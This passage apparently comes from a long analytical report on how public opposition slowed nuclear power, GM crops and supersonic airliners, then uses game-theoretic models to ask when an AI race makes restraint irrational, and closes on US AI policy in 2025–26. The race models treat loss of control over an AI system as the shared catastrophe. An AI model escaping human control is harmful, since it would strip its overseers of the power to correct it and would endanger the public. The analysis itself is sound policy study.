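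The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 frightened many more people than Three Mile Island had. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 per country in the 15 that were democracies in 1985, and by at most 0.3 in the rest.

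However, reactors that opened in 1987 had usually been ordered in the 1970s. American utilities had ordered none since 1978, so their fleet would have stopped growing in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, partly answers this objection by tracing the fall to longer construction delays in democracies, which an accident could cause at once. The effect is clearest in Italy, where voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum and all the country's plants had closed by 1990.

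Germany is the best evidence that opposition can defeat a technology whatever its economics, because it closed reactors it had already paid for. The anti-nuclear movement won an early victory at Wyhl in 1975, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor that the utility never built. The Green party grew partly out of such protests. In 2000 a government that included the Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors that year. After Russia cut off most of Germany's gas supply in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for only three and a half months beyond their deadline, and they closed in April 2023.

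Makarin and colleagues cite Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), who found that Germany burned more fossil fuel after the first nuclear plant closures. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures cost society three to eight billion euros a year.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting GM soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. The main varieties either tolerate a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. Weedkiller-tolerant soya covered 17 per cent of US soya land by 1997 and 85 per cent by 2004. Farmers in Argentina adopted it even faster.

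The first shipments of GM food reached Europe a few months after the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people through beef. GM food had not harmed anyone, but officials who said it was safe had lost much of their credibility. Supermarkets removed it from their own brands. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM products from October 1998 to May 2004, although no law prohibited approvals. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until stricter labelling and tracing rules were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

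The end of the moratorium changed little about what European farmers grow. They still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, where the pest it kills is common. At its peak it covered about a third of Spanish maize land. That suggests more farmers would have planted GM crops if governments had let them, at least where the crops solved a local problem. But Europe grows little soya or cotton, for which GM varieties have been most successful, so restricting GM crops cost its farmers less than it would have cost Argentina's.

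The EU also never stopped using GM crops. Each year it imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya beans and meal for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. Without cheap feed, European pig farmers would lose customers to foreign producers. Opposition kept GM crops out of Europe's fields, which was fairly cheap to do, but it did not stop the imports.

Brazil fits Dafoe's theory much better. In 1998 a court suspended approval of GM soya there. Farmers in the far south saw their Argentine neighbours growing soya more cheaply with GM seed, and smuggled the seed across the border. By 2003 there was so much of the illegal crop that the government authorised its sale, and a permanent law followed in 2005. Brazil is now one of the world's largest growers of GM crops.

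### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 Pan American, then the leading American international airline, took options on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. This foreign competition prompted President John F. Kennedy to announce an American rival the next day, with the government to pay most of the development costs.

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a bang. In 1964 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, arranged more than 1,200 of these sonic booms over Oklahoma City to test how people would react. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. Campaigners formed a national league against the boom, and others worried about airport noise and the upper atmosphere. Economists doubted that the planned American supersonic airliner would repay the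 public money spent on it. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, although Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were already making test flights.

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to surveys that showed public concern about noise. Pan American gave up its options on Concorde that January, before the ban took effect and the year's oil shock began, but the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, so the airline could anticipate it. Concorde carried about a hundred passengers and burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying more than three times as many. Only British Airways and Air France operated it in regular service, with fourteen aircraft between them, and they retired it in 2003.

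The Soviet Union had no organised protest movement against supersonic flight and no ban on it over land. Its state airline still withdrew the Tu-144 from passenger service in 1978, after about seven months of flights on the overland route between Moscow and Alma-Ata, because the aircraft was unreliable and burned a lot of fuel. Supersonic travel would therefore probably have stayed rare even without opposition. The American ban mattered most to later designers because it limited speed instead of noise. A company that made the boom quieter still could not have sold its aircraft for supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles.

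### What happened when competition returned

Governments now support all three technologies again, and officials often mention foreign rivals when explaining why. For nuclear power, the pressure is real. Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed Europeans the danger of relying on imported gas, and the data centres that run AI models need a lot of electricity at all hours. The surviving reactor at Three Mile Island shut in 2019. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* lists historically low gas prices and slow growth in demand among the reasons for American closures at the time. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for twenty years if the owner restarted it. By September 2026, 38 countries had endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*.

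Construction has not caught up with these plans. Work began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*. The world added 3 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that year and retired 3. Two-thirds of the retired capacity was in Belgium, which had repealed its nuclear phase-out law that May. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, from the industry group World Nuclear Association, counts eleven starts and calculates that tripling capacity would eventually require building at about six times the current rate. Over twenty years, China has gained about 50 reactors and the rest of the world has lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article hostile to nuclear power.

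A long pause also makes a restart more expensive. The two reactors that a Georgia utility finished at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites the US Department of Energy, which blamed the overruns partly on workers who lacked experience because the country had stopped building reactors for thirty years. To the extent that opponents caused the pause, its effects outlasted their movement.

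The EU is relaxing its policy on engineered crops only in part. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201 for new rules on plants from "new genomic techniques", which mostly edit a plant's own genes. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants whose changes could also have come from ordinary breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with larger changes stay under the old GM rules, and member states may still forbid farmers to grow them. Parliament also insisted that no plant engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide can qualify for the lighter rules. Those traits, which spread widely in the Americas, were the original targets of the protests, and they remain under strict control 28 years after the moratorium began. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force,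 in 2028 at the earliest.

WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) reports that Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, presented it as a choice for "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Such crops were already on sale, or nearly so, outside Europe. Competition may well have helped persuade the politicians, but they gave way on the kind of plant that worried the public least.

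In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, in an order titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". The agency missed the December deadline and published its proposal only on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would allow an aircraft to exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure of the boom at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's was nearly 2, so it would still be barred from supersonic flight over land. At the right height and speed, the atmosphere can bend the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over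 Land* (2026). The FAA also has to write rules for take-off and landing, and the ban will stand until it finishes everything, which it hopes to do by mid-2027.

No foreign airline flies a supersonic aircraft, so the order responds at most to a possible future rival. If the new aircraft really are inaudible from the ground, opponents also have not lost, since their main complaint was the noise.

These reversals give the theory only partial support. Brazil stopped refusing GM soya because of a competitor, but in the nuclear case many people simply changed their minds. Makarin and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans in favour of nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016. By 2025, Gallup found it had risen to about 61 per cent. The theory allows for long delays, and a defender can say that all three brakes are now coming off as it predicts. But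 they held for three to five decades, and the countries that applied them stayed rich and independent throughout.

### Conditions for an effective backlash

The three technologies suggest six conditions that help opponents to slow deployment. None of them held in every case.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A visible accident or local cost | American reactors after 1979, German closures after Fukushima, sonic booms | GM crops in Europe, where nobody had come to harm |
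| Points at which opponents can veto a project | American courts and licensing, EU approvals, the FAA's control of airspace | Brazil, where farmers ignored a court |
| Large fixed sites | Reactors at Wyhl and in the United States | GM crops in Europe |
| Available substitutes | American coal and gas, ordinary seed, slower jets | Germany in 2022–23, when gas was scarce |
| Weak pressure from foreign rivals | European maize, the overland ban after 1973 | The Senate's vote of 1971, with two foreign rivals in the air |
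| A divided industry | Nuclear power against coal and oil, European supermarkets against seed companies | The American airliner, which aircraft makers and trade unions both supported |

Accidents help opponents of a technology, but opponents can also win without one. In November 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. An accident may also have little effect. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on the former Soviet Union, observes that countries nearer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the accident. Ukraine still gets more than half its electricity from reactors.

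The evidence for veto points is stronger. France was as democratic as the United States, but its protesters had few chances to stop a nuclear plant once the government had decided to build it, while American opponents could challenge each plant in hearings and in court. European governments could likewise stop a GM crop by withholding their votes. A veto is easier to enforce on a large fixed site such as a reactor than on seeds, which can be hidden and smuggled across borders. That is why Brazil's court order failed. But Europe's farmers mostly obeyed the rules on GM crops, so fixed sites seem to matter mainly where the state is weak or the temptation to cheat is strong.

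A country can refuse a technology more easily when it has a substitute. Qian found that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Researchers can measure those reserves without knowing whether a country gave up nuclear power, which avoids the circular reasoning that makes "intense" competition hard to test. France and South Korea had little fossil fuel of their own and kept building reactors. Pressure from foreign rivals is hard to separate from the effect of fuel reserves, because a rival's reactors threaten only a country that cannot get similarly cheap power another way.

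Large reserves of fossil fuel also create companies and workers with a reason to oppose nuclear power. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil-fuel companies rose after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received more of this money then voted against nuclear power more often. There was no such pattern before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy. It seems that public fear came first and rival industries then used it. By contrast, thirty organisations from across the food business backed the new law on European crops in 2026, leaving the organic sector as its main opponent within the industry, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

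The evidence is strongest for vetoes and substitutes, but three technologies are too few to show precisely how much any condition matters. The three are also famous because opponents had some success, so they leave out cases like in vitro fertilisation, which spread despite fierce religious and ethical objections in the 1970s.

All six conditions concern deployment within one country or bloc. Opponents in the United States and Germany slowed reactor construction at home but had no say over what other countries built. The IEA reports that 94 per cent of the reactors on which work began worldwide in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

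## When does a race make holding back irrational?

A country that gives up a technology cannot stop its rivals from building it, so its best choice may depend on what it expects them to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when fear of a rival makes holding back a mistake. That depends largely on how dangerous the race is, how bad it would be to lose, and how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back.

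### A race between two players

Two players, states or companies, each decide whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. The scores here are invented, and higher is better. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both pay for the race and neither gains a lead.

In this game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. A player whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and a player whose rival races gets 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Many people who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, think their country is in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing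 to AGI* (2025) rejects this assumption, which it identifies as central to their view.

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out any danger to the winner. Suppose that racing could cause a disaster that hurts both players, whoever is responsible, such as the loss of control over an AI system. Let L be the expected loss to each player, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. A 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each player 20 gives an L of 2. Suppose also, for now, that both players lose L if anyone races, and that a second racer adds no further danger. Each player's payoffs are then:

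| A player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −L |
| Race | 4 − L | 1 − L |

If L is below 1, each player still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If L is above 1, a player whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, because 3 is more than 4 − L. But a player whose rival races still gains 1 by racing too, since it faces the threat of disaster either way. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

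Each player must therefore guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

Holding back: 3p − (1 − p)L

Racing: p(4 − L) + (1 − p)(1 − L) = 3p + 1 − L

Holding back is better by pL − 1, so a player should hold back when

p > 1/L

If L is 2, a player should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 20 per cent if L is 5.

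A greater danger therefore reduces the trust that restraint requires, but it never guarantees restraint. If two players are each certain that the other will race, both will race even if L is 1,000, because a player that held back would face the same expected loss and also fall behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

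Under this rule, people who agree about the rival and the prize can still give opposite advice if they disagree about the risk of disaster. An adviser who puts the chance of the 20-point disaster at 10 per cent has an L of 2 and should recommend holding back if the rival will probably hold back too. An adviser who puts it at 4 per cent has an L of 0.8 and should recommend racing whatever the rival does. Better intelligence about the rival would not settle their disagreement, because it is about the technology.

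*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked him in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. A player that believed L was above 1 would answer this way. The answer is weak evidence, though, because a company that intended to race anyway would lose nothing by giving it.

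### Does a second racer add to the danger?

People often defend racing by saying that if they do not build a dangerous technology, someone else will. This is a good argument only if a second racer adds little danger. Let M be the extra expected loss to both players when a second one joins the race. A player whose rival races now gets 1 − L − M by racing and −L by holding back, and the rule becomes:

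Hold back when pL + (1 − p)M > 1

If L and M are both above 1, holding back is always the better choice, even against a rival that is certain to race. An M below 1 also helps. With an L of 2 and an M of 0.5, the trust a player needs falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use their own formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

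How large M is for AI depends on what would cause the disaster. If the cause is a level of capability that nobody can control, the leader determines the danger and a follower adds little. If the cause is a mistake that any developer might make, a second developer could nearly double the danger. Economists have modeled both cases, but no disaster of this kind has happened, so there are no data from which to estimate either number.

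### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race that includes this choice. Each of the model's n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

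The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

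s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Greater enmity lowers safety because losing hurts more. Additional teams lower it because each team was less likely to win anyway and so risks less by being careless. A high μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

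| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Having more teams in a race usually makes it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

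Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and how much capability matters.

The percentages, which are not forecasts, are high partly because the model makes disaster certain if the winner takes no precautions. The model also gives teams no way to stay out, wait or make an agreement, so it shows how careful racers will be but not whether they should race at all.

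### When does information help?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how decisive a small lead is and found that races are usually more dangerous when it is more decisive. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, races are safer when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, except when small leads are highly decisive.

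The warning against information therefore depends partly on an extreme assumption about how races are won. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. In 1942, when the Manhattan Project's scientists still feared a German bomb, some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They were still uneasy when the first test went ahead in 1945.

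### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Dafoe, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. In this model, safety improvements can backfire by tempting states to use a version they would otherwise not have used.

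The worked game shows how this can happen. If L is 1.2, two players who trust each other hold back, and no disaster occurs. If researchers then make the technology safer and L falls to 0.8, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players race, each gets 0.2 instead of 3, and a disaster becomes possible. The harm comes from making the technology just safe enough that both players race. Further improvements would help, because once both are racing, any fall in L is a gain.

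The example assumes that safety research makes racing less dangerous without changing how much a competitor loses by waiting, so it does not show that such research is harmful. Research that would soon make the technology safe for everyone also reduces the loss from waiting, which favours restraint.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also questions whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. A state that is far behind may give up. But when enmity is high, a trailing state with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then do equally well with a safer version. Greater enmity never reduces the risk in this model, so reducing enmity is a safer policy than trying to adjust the gap between rivals.

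### When does regulation help?

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked when a regulator should require precautions. In their model, careful developers pay for precautions and move more slowly, while careless ones risk losing all their gains to a setback. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, as they do in Dafoe's account of how winning technologies spread.

Suppose that careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, that the race is short, and that the prize is far larger than the cost of precautions. Let r be the probability that a careless developer suffers a setback. Two careless developers share the prize sooner but risk a setback, so on average they earn 1.5(1 − r) times as much per unit of time as two careful ones. The careless pair therefore earns more if r is below about 33 per cent. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from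 a careful rival. If a developer is equally likely to face either kind of rival, it does better by being careless as long as r is below about 78 per cent.

Regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, because developers then cut corners even though they would all do better if none of them did. Below 33 per cent, compulsory precautions only slow down a race that benefits the developers. Developers are already careful out of self-interest when the risk is above 78 per cent. Han and colleagues found that under some conditions in long races, a regulator should even encourage risk-taking.

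These figures count only the developers' own gains and losses. If a setback also hurt the public, regulation would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The model still gives a reason to doubt that every race needs the same rule. A regulator has to know how risky the technology is and how soon the race may end, and people disagree widely about both for AI.

### What if coming second is bearable?

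The value of second place can matter as much as the loss from a disaster, though many models of races assume a single winner. In the worked game, a player that holds back while its rival races gets 0, before any loss from disaster. It might instead get 0.8, because it can buy or copy the technology soon afterwards. With an L of 2, it should then hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 17 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. If second place is worth more than 1 and L is above 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

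Now suppose that the loser gets −10, because the winner can dominate it permanently. With the same L of 2, a player needs to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Someone who expects AI to give the winner lasting control will therefore find restraint much harder to justify than someone who expects a market with several profitable companies, even if they agree on the risk of disaster.

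*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from the contest to be first. In the main example, three companies choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming research to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, it takes 69 months, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

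Several of these inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies race that fast, but not whether it has that effect on real companies.

Gan also considers a world where every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves everyone closer to the danger. The companies therefore slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, even without an agreement. Real companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. But the example shows that the reward for being first can drive a race even when everyone fears the result.

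### What if nobody knows where the race ends?

If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Each can foresee this, so holding back in the round before brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An uncertain ending can rescue it. Take the original game with no danger of disaster, and suppose that the players repeat it, with a probability d of another round each time. Both promise to hold back until someone races, and then to race for ever. A player that keeps the promise gets 3 in every round. One that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping the promise pays if

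3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d)

which is true when d is at least one third. Even a prisoner's dilemma therefore allows restraint if the players expect to meet again, but only if one round's lead does not settle the contest. If a player could win outright before its rival noticed, the threat to race later would be worthless.

People's behaviour varies more than this reasoning suggests. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race in which two companies choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development without knowing how many rounds there will be. It reports that people's strategies varied more than those of frontier language models, which tended towards extremes. A government may therefore misjudge a human rival if it relies on the theory or on a language model's predictions.

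*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms earn profits as long as no disaster occurs. A firm's profits rise with its own capability, at rate α, and fall as its rival's capability rises, at rate β. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research.

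The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is for both to race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain a safe pace. Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects. Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

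The worked game has the same three situations: racing is always better, the best choice depends on what the rival does, or holding back is better even if the rival races. These situations evidently do not require a single winner or a finish line. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep the race going, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

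A safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can see only the models their rivals have released, because a firm can build a lead in secret. In the middle range, a safe pace lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Inspections could shorten that delay, but they raise practical difficulties.

### What if one player is less afraid?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all teams equally, since they give every team a payoff of 0 after one. Real rivals may disagree about the danger. Suppose one player has an L of 5 and the other, who is less worried, has an L of 0.5. The less worried player always races. The other knows this and races too, because it expects −4 from racing and −5 from holding back.

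The more worried player can do better by compensating its rival. The less worried player gains only 0.5 by racing against someone who holds back, so an offer worth 0.6 is enough to stop it from racing. It then gets 3.6, while the worried player gets 2.4 instead of −4. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain, in which the weaker state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides expect to lose by breaking it. The main difficulty may be working out what the rival believes, since a state that hopes for compensation has a reason to pretend it is not afraid.

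A player may also suspect that its rival would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* studies this in a model where stopping is permanent. In one example, a firm gets 10 if both stop at once, about 1.2 if both race for ever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. If the rival would learn of the decision immediately, stopping first is better than racing for ever as long as the firm thinks the chance that its rival would follow is above about 5 per cent. That threshold rises the longer the rival would take to find out, and if the delay is long enough, stopping first is not better even for a firm that is certain its rival would follow.

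Faster news can also do harm. If two firms plan to stop on the same day and each can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the firms trust each other only moderately, this temptation can make a plan fail that would have worked with slower news.

### What if a state contains several racers?

The worked game treats a country as one player, but five American companies build frontier models. If each of a country's five companies independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 33 per cent. A rival with an L of 2 should then race, although it would hold back against any one of those companies alone. Its fear that at least one company will race would be reasonable even if their government sincerely wanted restraint.

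In most later models, as in Armstrong and colleagues', having more racers increases the danger. In Gan's model, adding companies makes every company race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

One company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

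A government could bind its own companies by law. But it may not want to, because the people who decide whether a country races can escape the losses, as Hoffman's kings did. If a leader expects to gain most of the prestige from winning and suffer only a small part of any disaster, L may be below 1 for the leader even when it is far above 1 for the country. Racing would then be rational for the leader even though it would be a mistake for almost everyone else.

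## Does rivalry between states speed AI up?

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. A belief like this speeds AI up only if a government acts on it, by funding AI, removing obstacles or declining to regulate, and only if companies would otherwise have developed it more slowly.

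### Why governments treat AI as strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a rough formula for when a government should treat a technology as strategic:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is how much the technology adds to a country's wealth or military strength. An externality is an effect on the rest of the country that the company or military service making the decision does not consider. Nationalisation is how far that effect stays inside one country rather than also reaching its rivals. Because the factors multiply, a zero on any of them makes the product zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no attention from the top of government. ITER, a fusion experiment run by 35 nations, is important and very hard for others to repeat, but its discoveries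 will reach all its members.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. In the cumulative logic, an early lead makes it harder for others to enter. China's makers of aircraft engines have had government support for years but still trail the leaders, because research is expensive and much of the skill comes only with practice. In the infrastructure logic, the benefits of a technology spread so widely that whoever pays for it cannot capture them all. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them. In the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers and has no substitute. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and a British blockade cut Germany off from this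 raw material for explosives.

Advanced chips fit the dependency logic best, since a blockade of Taiwan or an earthquake there could stop most of the supply. Two logics can conflict over the machines that make chips. American firms had about half the world market for these machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell them to China exploits China's dependence, but it also gives up revenue that American firms need to stay ahead and that may go to European and Japanese competitors instead.

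Ding and Dafoe thought officials paid too much attention to dependency. They considered AI strategic mainly as infrastructure, because it could improve work in almost every industry. A model whose weights anyone can download has a low strategic level under their formula, however useful it is, because rivals share the benefit. They expected military leads to be short where armed forces build on open civilian research, as in image recognition, and longer where engineers have to fit AI into a complicated weapon.

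The formula can also be applied to data centres, although their boom came later. A data centre stays in the country where it is built, and a shortage of computing power would hold back many other businesses. The externality is the doubtful factor, because if companies are already building as much as the country can use, the government adds little by hurrying them. Some of the externalities are also negative, such as higher electricity bills for the neighbours, and these are a reason to build more slowly.

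The formula is advice to governments, not a description of how they behave. During the rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s, American officials listed critical technologies mostly by importance and seldom asked where companies or the armed services would fail to act without help. The Pentagon's weapons used 400 programming languages and variants, and it admitted to a software crisis. Yet the office in charge of introducing a common language never had a budget above $7 million. Fear of a rival can therefore make a technology a national priority without sending money where it would do the most good.

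### What Washington has done

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan presents the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and lists more than ninety measures, from removing regulations that might hold AI back to training electricians for data centres. On the same day Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, partly by sparing them long environmental reviews and offering federal land. His order replaced a January 2025 order from President Joe Biden that had also offered federal land to AI developers and cited national security. Both administrations wanted AI infrastructure built quickly even though they disagreed about regulating AI, which is some evidence that the pressure does not come from one president's preferences.

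Federal permits account for only part of the delay, however. Most data centres stand on private land, where state and local governments decide whether to approve them, and builders also have to wait for grid connections and gas turbines.

Trump has used the rivalry with China mainly as a reason not to regulate. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he worried about giving up America's lead and thought winning would itself help with the risks. In a television interview in November, he said he did not mind guardrails, but also said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That argument holds only if a second racer adds little to the danger, as the worked game in the previous section showed.

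At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). That week he also said he and President Xi Jinping would work together on reasonable rules, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*. His position on guardrails had softened since September. The rivalry was no weaker, but American politics had changed because the Democrats had won the midterm elections.

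It is also hard to know how much the United States would have regulated AI without competition from China. The country had no serious rival in computing in the 1990s, yet the Clinton administration announced that private companies should lead the internet's development and that government should avoid undue restrictions. The United States might well have taken the same light approach to AI without a rival.

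### What the armed forces buy

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum that put careful governance first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new priority as speed of adoption.

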